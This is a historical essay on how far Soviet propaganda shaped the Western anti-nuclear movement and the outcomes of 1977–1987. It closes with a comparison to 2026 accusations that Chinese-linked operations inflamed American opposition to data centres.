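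END hesitated before supporting the group. The first reports had come through the Western press, sometimes from sources hostile to the peace movement, and several members had been refused permission to emigrate from the Soviet Union. END's organisers wondered whether Cold War propagandists were using the group to embarrass Moscow and divide Western campaigners. They decided that an unofficial group could publicise its message only through the Western press, and that the Soviet authorities had caused the scandal themselves by harassing it. The Voice of America, the US government's radio station, publicised the group, and Reagan cited its treatment as an example of Soviet hypocrisy. This attention did not make the group an American creation, and the same reasoning applies to Soviet praise for the freeze.

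About 300 Scandinavians on a peace march passed through Moscow that July, accompanied by members of the Soviet Peace Committee. The marchers decided not to visit the Trust Group, partly because they were determined to stay neutral. Only one marcher, Danielle Grunberg, went. Her sponsors included END and CND. The journalist Jean Stead, who went with her, counted ten KGB men in cars outside the flat. Stead thought the other marchers had made a mistake by not going.

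Western groups that protested to Moscow received long telegrams from Zhukov. He told END that the authorities were not repressing a single representative of the Soviet peace movement. He said Medvedkov and Khronopulo had beaten a woman on a bus. The group said a woman and some rowdy youths had followed the two men to a railway station, where she pushed Khronopulo and then shouted at him to take his hands off her. END thought Western protests might have helped secure Batovrin's release in September, but it had no proof.

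Campaigners directed by Moscow would have kept quiet about all this or repeated Zhukov's story. END, CND and many of the American groups instead sided against Moscow in the middle of the campaign against NATO's missiles, when a quarrel could only distract from it.

### Bukovsky's objection

Bukovsky spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals before the authorities expelled him in 1976. He made two arguments against the peace movement, only one of which can be answered from the movement's records.

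Bukovsky first argued that a "handful of scoundrels", on instructions from Moscow, manipulated everyone else. He traced the plan to a World Peace Council meeting in Sofia in September 1980, where 2,260 delegates adopted a programme that included a disarmament week from 24 to 31 October 1981. Huge crowds marched in European capitals that October, and he asked how Soviet officials could have known this a year in advance unless they were running the movement. CND's leaders replied that the United Nations had established the annual week in 1978. The London march fell within that week, but the Bonn march took place two weeks earlier. Forsberg's Call and the END appeal also predated the Sofia meeting by five months. Bukovsky also asked why people had suddenly become afraid of nuclear war. Wittner's explanation, which the Wilson Center summarises, is that protest had risen and fallen with perceived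 nuclear crises since Hiroshima.

The second is the realist argument about unequal pressure, which does not depend on manipulation. Bukovsky accepted that the "overwhelming majority" of the protesters were well-intentioned and frightened, but pointed out that the Soviet people had "no way of pressuring their government to do anything".

Some critics on the left had similar worries. The British magazine Solidarity (1983), unconnected with the Polish trade union, said that many CND marchers were so afraid of nuclear war that they had stopped caring what kind of society they would survive in, and that this fear affected their attitude to the Soviet Union. It described this as a bigger problem than outright support for the Soviet Union.

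Much of the movement's own evidence supports Bukovsky on this point. Burke found that campaigners directed most of their efforts at their own governments, because those governments had made the decisions they opposed. Mikhail Ostrovsky, a Trust Group member whom the authorities allowed to emigrate in 1982, said that the danger of war would end only if Soviet citizens could demonstrate and press their leaders as Americans did. He had once been amazed to see Western marchers on Soviet television carrying handmade signs, which nobody carried at the official marches in Moscow. By Wittner's figures, some five million people joined antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983, while the Trust Group had about 2,000 supporters in the whole Soviet Union. A British diplomatic telegram from that December, *Soviet Unofficial Peace Movement* (1983), records that the authorities had repeatedly stopped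 the group from reaching the British embassy to collect a reply from Margaret Thatcher.

Soviet officials defended the difference openly. According to The Spectator (1983), when the Soviet scholar Yevgeny Primakov was asked where to find the Soviet equivalent of Greenham Common, the British base where women were camping to protest cruise missiles, he said that Western countries needed protest movements because their governments were preparing for war. He said the Soviet government already wanted what its people wanted, so a peace movement there had no reason to oppose it. Crisis Magazine's *Independent Soviet Peace Movement* quotes Soviet experts who assessed the Trust Group's appeal for the authorities and said more bluntly that the Western peace movement could serve as "an effective reserve" in the struggle against imperialism.

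The campaigners had two answers. One was to help build the missing pressure in the East. Bukovsky himself recommended something close to this, urging sincere Western activists to work with the people of the Soviet bloc and not with their rulers, and END had set out to do that in April 1980. The effort had some success. In May 1987 the Polish group Freedom and Peace held a seminar in Warsaw for more than 200 people, 65 of them from abroad, despite arrests and other attempts by the authorities to prevent it. But the American missiles had begun to arrive in 1983, when independent groups in the East were still far too small to win any Soviet concession in return for a Western one.

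Thompson gave the other answer in a letter to *The Times*, which an opponent quoted against him in *The Slippery and Convoluted Views of E P Thompson*. If NATO countries rejected the missiles under popular pressure and the Soviet Union did not instantly halt and then reduce its SS-20s, he wrote, Western campaigns for one-sided disarmament "would at once lose their popular support". Soviet leaders who exploited Western restraint would therefore have lost a movement they found very useful. This is a reasonable reply to Bukovsky because it relies on Western voters rather than Soviet goodwill. Its weakness is that NATO would have had to give up the missiles first, and a disappointed public might have taken years to agree to them again. NATO deployed the missiles, so Thompson's prediction was never tested. The movement's letters and minutes can show that he meant what he wrote, but not that Soviet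 leaders would have behaved as he hoped.

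## Whether the Soviet effort changed the outcome

Any claim that Soviet help changed a Western decision depends on a guess about what would have happened if people had feared the same weapons but Moscow had not got involved. Evidence can make one guess more plausible than another, for instance by showing that opposition to a weapon began before the Soviet campaign or that a vote was decided by a wide margin, but it can't make the guess certain.

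It is easier to compare what Moscow wanted with what it got.

| Decision | What Moscow wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron bomb, 1977–78 | Cancellation | Carter deferred production, but American factories made the components |
| West German and British elections, 1983 | Governments that would refuse the missiles | Parties that supported the missiles won both |
| Deployments from November 1983 | No American missiles, and no loss of SS-20s | Missiles went to Britain, West Germany, Italy and later Belgium |
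| House freeze votes, 1982 and 1983 | Pressure on Reagan to stop new weapons | The freeze lost by two votes, then won by 129, and stopped no weapon |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Removal of the American missiles at a low price | Both sides gave up their missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many |

### The neutron bomb

Carter's decision on the neutron bomb is the best candidate for a Soviet success. The weapon was mainly a warhead for Lance, a short-range missile that NATO would have fired at advancing Soviet tanks. The Washington Post revealed it on 6 June 1977. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) uses declassified White House records to reconstruct what followed. By the start of July, Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, who had seen Hiroshima after the bombing, was trying to remove the weapon's funding from the budget. The CIA dated the first sustained Soviet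 propaganda to early July, according to InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* (2018). The Soviet campaign therefore began several weeks after the American debate did.

The CIA took the repetition of identical themes as a sign of Soviet direction. One theme was that the neutron bomb killed people but spared buildings. A young man in Yazoo City, Mississippi, raised that objection with Carter on 21 July 1977, but a reporter had asked John F. Kennedy much the same question in August 1961. People can think of such an obvious objection on their own, so its repetition isn't necessarily a sign of Soviet direction.

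Carter's main difficulty was with his allies. On 25 July his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told him that they would accept the warhead if pressed but would "breathe easier" if he cancelled it. Carter did not want to build a weapon for Europe unless European governments first agreed to take it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, would agree only if another country on the continent did too, so Britain's agreement did not meet his condition. By mid-March 1978 the Dutch parliament had formally barred the weapon from the Netherlands, according to *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

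On 31 March the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, went to Hamburg to warn Schmidt that Carter was leaning against producing the weapon. In the State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Christopher named the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium as the allies with reservations. Schmidt, who had spent months persuading others to support the weapon, "could not hide his astonishment". A week later Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, deferred production and said that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint.

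Wittner calls this the administration's "greatest concession to public pressure". Viola disagrees, arguing that Carter came to doubt the weapon's military value but was willing at every stage to produce it if two continental allies agreed in advance to take it. At the main committee meeting on the subject, in November 1977, officials mentioned public opinion only once. But the allied governments hesitated largely because of their voters, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

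Inside the White House, the Soviet campaign strengthened the case for the neutron bomb. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his deputy, David Aaron, wanted to go ahead partly because stopping would give Moscow a propaganda victory. When Carter leaned towards outright cancellation in March 1978, Brzezinski used this argument to persuade him to defer the decision instead. The United States continued making the components, and in March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Reagan decided in 1981 to produce the finished weapons but keep them in storage, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts.

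Soviet help could still have changed the decision by turning an allied government against hosting the neutron bomb when it would otherwise have agreed. One more continental host would have satisfied Schmidt, and on Viola's evidence Carter would probably then have gone ahead. The Netherlands is the most likely case. Religious peace groups helped the Dutch Communists' Stop the Neutron Bomb campaign spread far beyond the party. But those groups had their own objections to nuclear weapons, and three other governments also had doubts. Without any Soviet campaign, Carter would probably still have lacked a second host, though it is possible that the Dutch would have agreed after a year with less protest.

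Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that the Soviet operation probably shaped Carter's view "to some extent". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, gave Moscow full credit in 1984. He also estimated that Moscow spent about $100 million on the campaign, though a former Soviet official interviewed for InsideHook's article doubted that figure.

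Soviet leaders drew a bolder conclusion than Gates. *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear Weapons Forces in Europe* (Rothenberg, 1982), a study for the Pentagon, found that they saw the deferral as proof that they could sway Western security decisions, and turned next to the Euromissiles. Their campaign against the neutron bomb may have helped bring about those missiles. Aaron said in 1986 that without the "neutron bomb fiasco" the United States would have had less need to respond to the SS-20s. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought the affair had shaken European confidence in American protection, which the new missiles were supposed to restore.

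Schmidt also lost the warhead as a bargaining chip. He had hoped to trade it for SS-20s or, preferably, Soviet tanks. When Christopher asked whether a decision against the weapon might still influence Soviet behaviour, Schmidt asked him what Carter had got for cancelling the B-1 bomber the year before. Within weeks Brezhnev promised not to produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. He gave up little, because NATO wanted the warhead to stop Soviet tanks and had far fewer tanks of its own. Krauthammer's argument about lost leverage fits this episode well.

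### The elections and the deployments of 1983

Moscow had more at stake in the Euromissiles but had less success. In January 1983 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went to Bonn to argue against the missiles, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, received the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, Hans-Jochen Vogel, in Moscow. In the West German election on 6 March, Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats, who supported deployment, won 48.8 percent of the vote to the Social Democrats' 38.2 percent. The Greens entered parliament for the first time, with 5.6 percent. In Britain, Labour promised to refuse cruise missiles and won 27.6 percent on 9 June, its lowest share since 1918. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won a majority of 144 seats.

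Both elections were about more than missiles. West Germans were worried about unemployment, while Thatcher had won the Falklands War and faced a divided opposition. In polls, more people often opposed the missiles than supported them, so some voters who disliked the missiles probably voted for governments that wanted them. Soviet help could have changed these results only by backfiring, since the parties Moscow preferred lost. It may have lost them some votes, but hardly enough to explain defeats of that size.

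The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament approved deployment by 286 votes to 226, and Pershings began to arrive the next day. The Social Democrats, who had governed when NATO took its decision, voted against deployment. At a special congress a few days earlier, almost all their delegates had rejected the missiles over Schmidt's objections. Protest had helped to change a major party's policy, but only after the party lost office in October 1982. Its coalition partner had changed sides, chiefly over economic policy. If that coalition had survived another year, the outcome would have been much less certain.

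In *War by Other Means* (1991), the historian Jeffrey Herf treats the parliamentary vote as the turning point. In his account, Soviet leaders expected democratic politics to win them what their negotiators could not, but West German politicians who held to the NATO decision defeated them. This is a strong account of 1983, and it also suggests that Moscow's hopes for the protests harmed Soviet interests. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, had sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and kept out the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. If Soviet leaders did so because they thought protesters would get the missiles cancelled without Soviet concessions, they overestimated what their campaign could achieve.

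Belgium hesitated until March 1985 before accepting its first missiles. In June 1984 the Dutch cabinet said it would not take its 48 cruise missiles if, on 1 November 1985, the Soviet Union had no more than the 378 SS-20s it had already deployed. NATO counted 441 on that date, and the Dutch government agreed to deployment, but the INF Treaty was signed before the missiles arrived.

The Dutch case was a partial test of E. P. Thompson's prediction that Western campaigns would lose popular support if Moscow answered restraint with more SS-20s. The Dutch campaign kept its support, and about 3.7 million people signed a petition against the cruise missiles in 1985. The government changed its position because it kept to a condition it had announced in advance. Churches and other independent groups had led the protests from the start, so the delay would probably have happened without Soviet help.

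### The freeze in Congress

The American freeze campaign had its narrowest defeat on 5 August 1982, when the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that Reagan preferred, which put arms reductions first. If one member had switched sides, the substitute would have failed on a tie. Almost any influence could have decided a vote that close, including a wish not to be seen agreeing with Moscow.

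That November the Democrats gained 26 House seats during a recession, and voters approved 36 of 39 freeze referendums, according to *How We Ended the Cold War*, a 1999 essay in The Nation that credits the peace movement with much of the result. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Sixty-five members would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The FBI had found no Soviet control of the campaign, and voters had given members of Congress ample reason to support the freeze, so the resolution would almost certainly have passed without Soviet help.

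But the resolution did not stop any weapons program. It would only have told the president what to seek in negotiations. To pass it, its supporters accepted an amendment that would have ended any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks after the vote, the House released money for the MX, one of the missiles a freeze would have halted. The Republican Senate rejected a freeze that October.

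The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf looked for effects beyond roll-call votes. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), he argued that protest can change arms policy by making inaction more likely to lose politicians votes, by helping them form new coalitions, and by supplying ideas that officials then use. He concluded that protest helped push the Reagan administration into arms talks. Officials sometimes admitted this. One told the New York Times in May 1982 that the administration wanted a simple plan on record quickly, to take "some of the steam out of the nuclear freeze movements". This is better evidence than a protester's claim of success because it shows what worried the people making policy.

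### Three explanations of the INF Treaty

Reagan had made his best-known offer, the "zero option", on 18 November 1981. The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Michael Deaver, who managed Reagan's public image, said it "was our response to the antinuke people". The British campaigner Mary Kaldor recalled a senior official telling her, "We got the idea from your banners." Moscow refused, and Rothenberg thought the offer had put it on the defensive because it had to explain its refusal.

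Six years later the zero option became the basis of the INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty eliminated the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared because it could reach its targets within minutes. But in 1979 they had hoped to keep it out of Europe without giving up the SS-20s.

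The best argument against the campaigners comes from people who credit Western firmness. They point out that Gorbachev could not have traded away SS-20s for American missiles that NATO had never deployed. If the campaigners had prevented the deployment in 1983, he would have had less reason to offer anything. Yet firmness alone produced no treaty. Soviet leaders of the old school remained in power for 16 months after the first American missiles arrived, and they broke off the talks and put more missiles in Eastern Europe. Some prominent advocates of a strong defence, including Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, criticised the eventual treaty.

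Wittner and The Nation give much more credit to protest. Public pressure helped produce the zero option and made a treaty popular, with more than 80 percent of Americans approving of it. Wittner also cites Gorbachev's statement that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, scientists and physicians. But Gorbachev had reason to flatter Western audiences, and most campaigners had wanted NATO to give up its missiles without waiting for a treaty.

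The remaining explanation is that Gorbachev changed course for his own reasons. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he refused to sign a separate agreement on the missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for space-based missile defences. Western scientists with access to him advised him to drop that condition, as did the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov at a Moscow forum in February 1987. Gorbachev dropped it at the end of that month, and nothing NATO did that month explains the timing. The treaty followed in December.

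These explanations mostly account for different parts of the result. Protest helped shape the offer, deployment gave the West something to trade, and Gorbachev accepted terms that his predecessors had refused. His change of course looks the most necessary of the three. He might have reduced the SS-20s even without American missiles to trade them for, since he announced large cuts in conventional forces in December 1988 without demanding equal ones in return. But he would have had less reason to give up all of them. None of the explanations requires Soviet money or front organisations. If Soviet support made the protests larger, it may have helped prompt the offer that ended in the destruction of the SS-20s.

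### Influence in the other direction

Some of Gorbachev's ideas came from the West. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Soviet archives to argue that foreign scientists and activists had influenced the thinking behind his policies. Forsberg and several European researchers had proposed armies that could defend territory but not invade. According to Evangelista, the idea caught on in the Soviet Union after Gorbachev came to power. Georgy Arbatov, an influential Kremlin adviser, sat on an international commission led by the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. In 1982 the commission argued that rivals could be secure only by taking each other's security into account. Arbatov later wrote that the commission's work had greatly influenced his view of international relations.

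The best-documented channel ran through Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account of it by three physicists who worked with him. After Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Velikhov set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. It wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defences. Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, replied that they did, and the two groups began visiting each other.

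A counterintelligence officer could reasonably have suspected this committee, because it had an official sponsor and a name like a front organisation's, and it courted American critics of an American weapon. But its members also argued with their own government. Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy and later his successor, led studies that advised Soviet leaders not to build a version of SDI, because cheap countermeasures would be enough. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser to him. Von Hippel (2013) wrote that in 1983 and 1984 the Americans had not known Velikhov was part of Gorbachev's "brain trust".

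The Americans cannot take all the credit. *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (Velikhov, 1989) dated Soviet scientists' efforts to discourage missile defence to the 1970s, well before Velikhov's committee existed. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran are also describing their own achievements, but they can show some direct results, above all on nuclear testing.

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. He extended the halt through 1986, although the United States continued testing. The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda and said the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. The halt was certainly meant to influence Western opinion, but it also meant that the closed society was restraining itself without the open one, which was the reverse of what realists had feared.

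The main technical objection to a test ban was that a country could cheat. American opponents claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken an underground explosion's seismic signal 300-fold by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Seismologists thought they could detect much smaller tests by monitoring higher frequencies, where explosions stand out from earthquakes. In September 1979 a Norwegian array had detected a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, in a band of 3.2 to 5.2 hertz while a distant earthquake dominated the lower frequencies.

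In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the council and the Soviet Academy jointly monitor both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. The permanent instruments went into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Soviet governments had resisted American demands for inspections since the 1950s, but a private group now had instruments near their main test site. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

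The project affected Congress almost at once. In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet "display of openness" had a dramatic effect on the House. If they are right, Soviet conduct influenced this vote far more clearly than it had influenced the freeze votes, and did so publicly, through a real concession that Americans could check. The Senate took six more years to agree, and George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992.

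Openness also had limits. In 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress to a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the American government said violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was built to give early warning of an attack and could not have directed a defence. But the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward, so the radar still violated it. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. The Soviet Union had cheated, as Gray's side expected, but the United States had noticed before the radar was in use, which is the advance notice Jervis wanted from inspection.

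## Chinese-linked operations in American AI debates

Historians could not read East German officials' plans for the Western peace movement until communist rule collapsed. In 2026, investigators of Chinese operations saw some of the operators' instructions within months, because the operators had typed them into ChatGPT. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a commercial stake in the debate the operators were trying to influence, as did many of the others who made accusations that year. The debate was about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, and especially about their effect on household electricity bills.

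### The accounts OpenAI banned

The first detailed evidence appeared on 10 June in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and asked for short comments and images claiming that AI was driving up power bills. For one set of comic strips, they used a real regional newspaper's reporting on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be ready for peak demand. They wanted to blame data centres for rising auction prices and claim that households would end up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results beside links to real news stories, with hashtags that included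 #datacentersuccess, which did not fit the campaign's message.

The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, and data centres were only part of their job. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad, but it refused. They used it to edit work reports on how to run believable Facebook accounts and keep spares in case Facebook closed them. A contractor has to show a client that it is busy, much as KGB officers could count articles that nobody read as output. The posts therefore don't prove that anyone in Beijing had made American data centres a priority.

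The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technological dominance. Its operators specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called his accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Some of the vocabulary suggested a link with China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators. It also connected them with a set of X accounts that began falsely claiming in late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

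OpenAI placed this second operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, published the scale in 2020.

| Category | How far the message has travelled |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
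| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| Six | It prompts a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale mostly measures an operation's reach, not whether it changes people's minds. OpenAI did not give the data-centre campaign its own category but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Nimmo told reporters that the debate existed before the operation tried to interfere in it.

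OpenAI needs data centres, and the false claims about stolen data targeted its own product. The company described American data centres as a foundation of "the broader democratic AI ecosystem", which makes opposition to them sound like a threat to democracy. It would have benefited from finding that China had stirred up the opposition, so its admission that the campaign failed deserves weight, as the FBI's did in 1983.

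But OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reported that this seemed to be the first China-linked operation the company had caught working on the subject. OpenAI noted that Chinese strategy favours Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no American company could watch. According to Andy Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), Darren Linvill, who co-leads a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, thought that a government serious about covertly shaping this debate would probably not have used an OpenAI product. The operation OpenAI caught looks minor, and it reveals little about what a more careful one might be doing.

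### X's two hundred accounts

On 27 August X's safety team said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). These accounts wrote about strained power grids and rising bills, and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X has an interest in the matter because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

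Only one in a thousand of the suspected accounts had posted about data centers. X's finding supports the claim that Chinese operators amplified the opposition, but the article's headline implies that they helped cause it. The article itself says that "organic opposition to data centers is very real".

Industry groups made a broader claim in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. They had collected hostile posts from accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and from "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that was run from Bangladesh. The groups believed China and its proxies were behind many such posts, but admitted they could not say how many. None of the sample posts came from an account in China. Masley's more ordinary explanation is that people who run such pages for money write about whatever is getting attention.

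According to Masley, the security firm Alethea also looked at state media and found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets between January and June 2026, a small fraction of their coverage of AI. The covert activity it described was mainly Russian and included two fake stories about data centres in Armenia. Masley considers this the most serious evidence of foreign interference he has seen, though it did not show that anyone's opinion had changed.

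### The Singham network

The most ambitious accusation came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry and for American leadership in computing. Its head of research, Sam Lyman, used to direct public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital-assets and AI infrastructure company. In *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published in May, Lyman (2026) blamed Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American non-profits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires.

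The state media evidence is easy to check. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for a spike in American energy prices, and in March 2026 *China Daily* ran a story on soaring electricity bills. Lyman pointed out that China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres, which is a good reason to doubt that these outlets care about American bills. But they published under their own names, so their stories would have been propaganda rather than an active measure under the State Department's 1987 definition. WIRED noted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that American outlets had published countless stories on the same topics.

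Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai and sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, in 2017 for a reported $785 million. Entities he controlled sent about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups in his network worked together and closely followed Chinese government positions. Singham told the newspaper that he did not take orders from any government. His network supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. In January 2026 CodePink denounced two of Meta's data-centre projects and linked them to a "new Cold War on China".

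Singham's payments are well documented, but a Chinese source for the money is not. Lyman relied on a 2024 charge sheet in which Delhi police, investigating an Indian news site, called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet sets out what the police hope to prove. Although no new evidence had appeared, Lyman wrote by the end of his report that the payments had been "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, and Senator Tom Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the same thing.

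Lyman acknowledged that prosecutors had not charged any group in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register. In late June Fox News reported that a Manhattan grand jury was examining alleged financial crimes by Singham (Nomani 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). A grand jury can demand records before prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone, so it may yet find more. Soviet subsidies to the American Communist Party also took years to confirm.

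### The $23.6 billion claim

In a second report, published on 29 June, Lyman examined the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party whose leaders include executives of Singham's non-profits. He documented its part in 21 local campaigns in 14 states, which he linked to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. He valued the delayed, reduced or blocked investment at $23.6 billion. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, a web page of supporting data, lists the five projects that make up this sum.

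| Project | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The developer withdrew after residents and the party organised against it |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits after a party petition gained over 20,000 signatures |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city council voted 7–0 against the project, which moved to land outside the city |
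| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The council voted 7–0 against rezoning after the party brought residents out |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew minutes before a vote it was likely to lose |

DeForest accounts for just over half of the total. Masley found that an ordinary residents' group led that campaign while the party "provided support", and that a local news investigation into the project's secrecy agreements had also turned people against it. The Tucson project is going ahead on its new site. Excluding DeForest and Tucson leaves $8 billion. The clearest case is the Prince George's County project, about a fifth of the total, where the local public radio station described the party as leading the fight.

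Even in Maryland, the evidence does not establish a link to Beijing. Lyman did not show that Singham funds the party, which dates from 2004, well before he built his network. A wealthy former associate of Singham's says the party controls two of the non-profits. If so, the money was going to an existing Marxist group rather than creating one.

China can be blamed for a council's vote only if Beijing directed Singham, his money supported the party's work, the party steered the local campaign and the campaign decided the vote. If each of these claims independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, which is a generous assumption, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

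Masley thinks that much of the opposition to data centres is mistaken and that careless American journalism helped to spread it, so he would have had some reason to welcome proof that foreigners were responsible. In his critique, he concedes that the Singham network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and tries to influence American debate. But he suspects that the party would probably have joined these protests anyway, as it joins most popular protests in search of recruits.

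### Money from Europe

The European donors are a separate matter, although politicians often mixed them up with China. In April the American Energy Institute, which attacks environmental campaigns against energy projects, reported that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from donors in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, told The Center Square that the opposition "is not organic or purely local". In his opinion article *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China*, he called the opposition "a foreign-influenced campaign dressed as local concern".

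The largest donor was the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, who gave nearly $14 million. Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* lists about $7.5 million to the Indivisible Project, $4.4 million to Americans for Financial Reform, $2.1 million to the Sierra Club and $50,000 to Greenpeace USA. All four groups signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a national moratorium on new data centres. But they also work on many other causes, and Masley found that most of the $39 million arrived over ten years or more, largely before the building boom began. Nobody has published how much of it paid for work against data centres.

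Lyman's larger figure, more than $2 billion, was for what six foreign-linked charitable funders had given to American advocacy groups of all kinds. He connected one of them, the Oak Foundation in Geneva, to China because it had supported work on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In 2018, for example, the foundation gave an American climate organisation $1 million to make the programme "greener". China was then the biggest public financier of coal power in developing countries, so a climate funder had an obvious reason to take an interest.

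American law bars foreigners from giving money to candidates but allows them to support non-profit groups. Voters may still want to know about such gifts, and the political fund of Wyss, a Swiss billionaire worried about the climate, does not generally have to reveal its contributors. But the realist argument is about rival states seeking a relative advantage, so it does not apply to him.

More than 230 organisations signed the December letter, and Masley found only two with even loose ties to Singham's network. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days later. Lyman thought this speed suggested coordination, but three and a half months is plenty of time to draft a bill. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China. Beijing and a think tank that Singham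 funds have long opposed such controls, so the bill seems unlikely to be their work.

### Congress and the White House

On 4 June three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They said evidence "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns, and cited Lyman's first report and another from Power The Future, which describes itself as "fighting for American energy workers" (*PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors*, 2026). Scott (2026) observed in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* that the cited reports did not establish direct coordination between any foreign government and a particular American campaign. They showed funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology.

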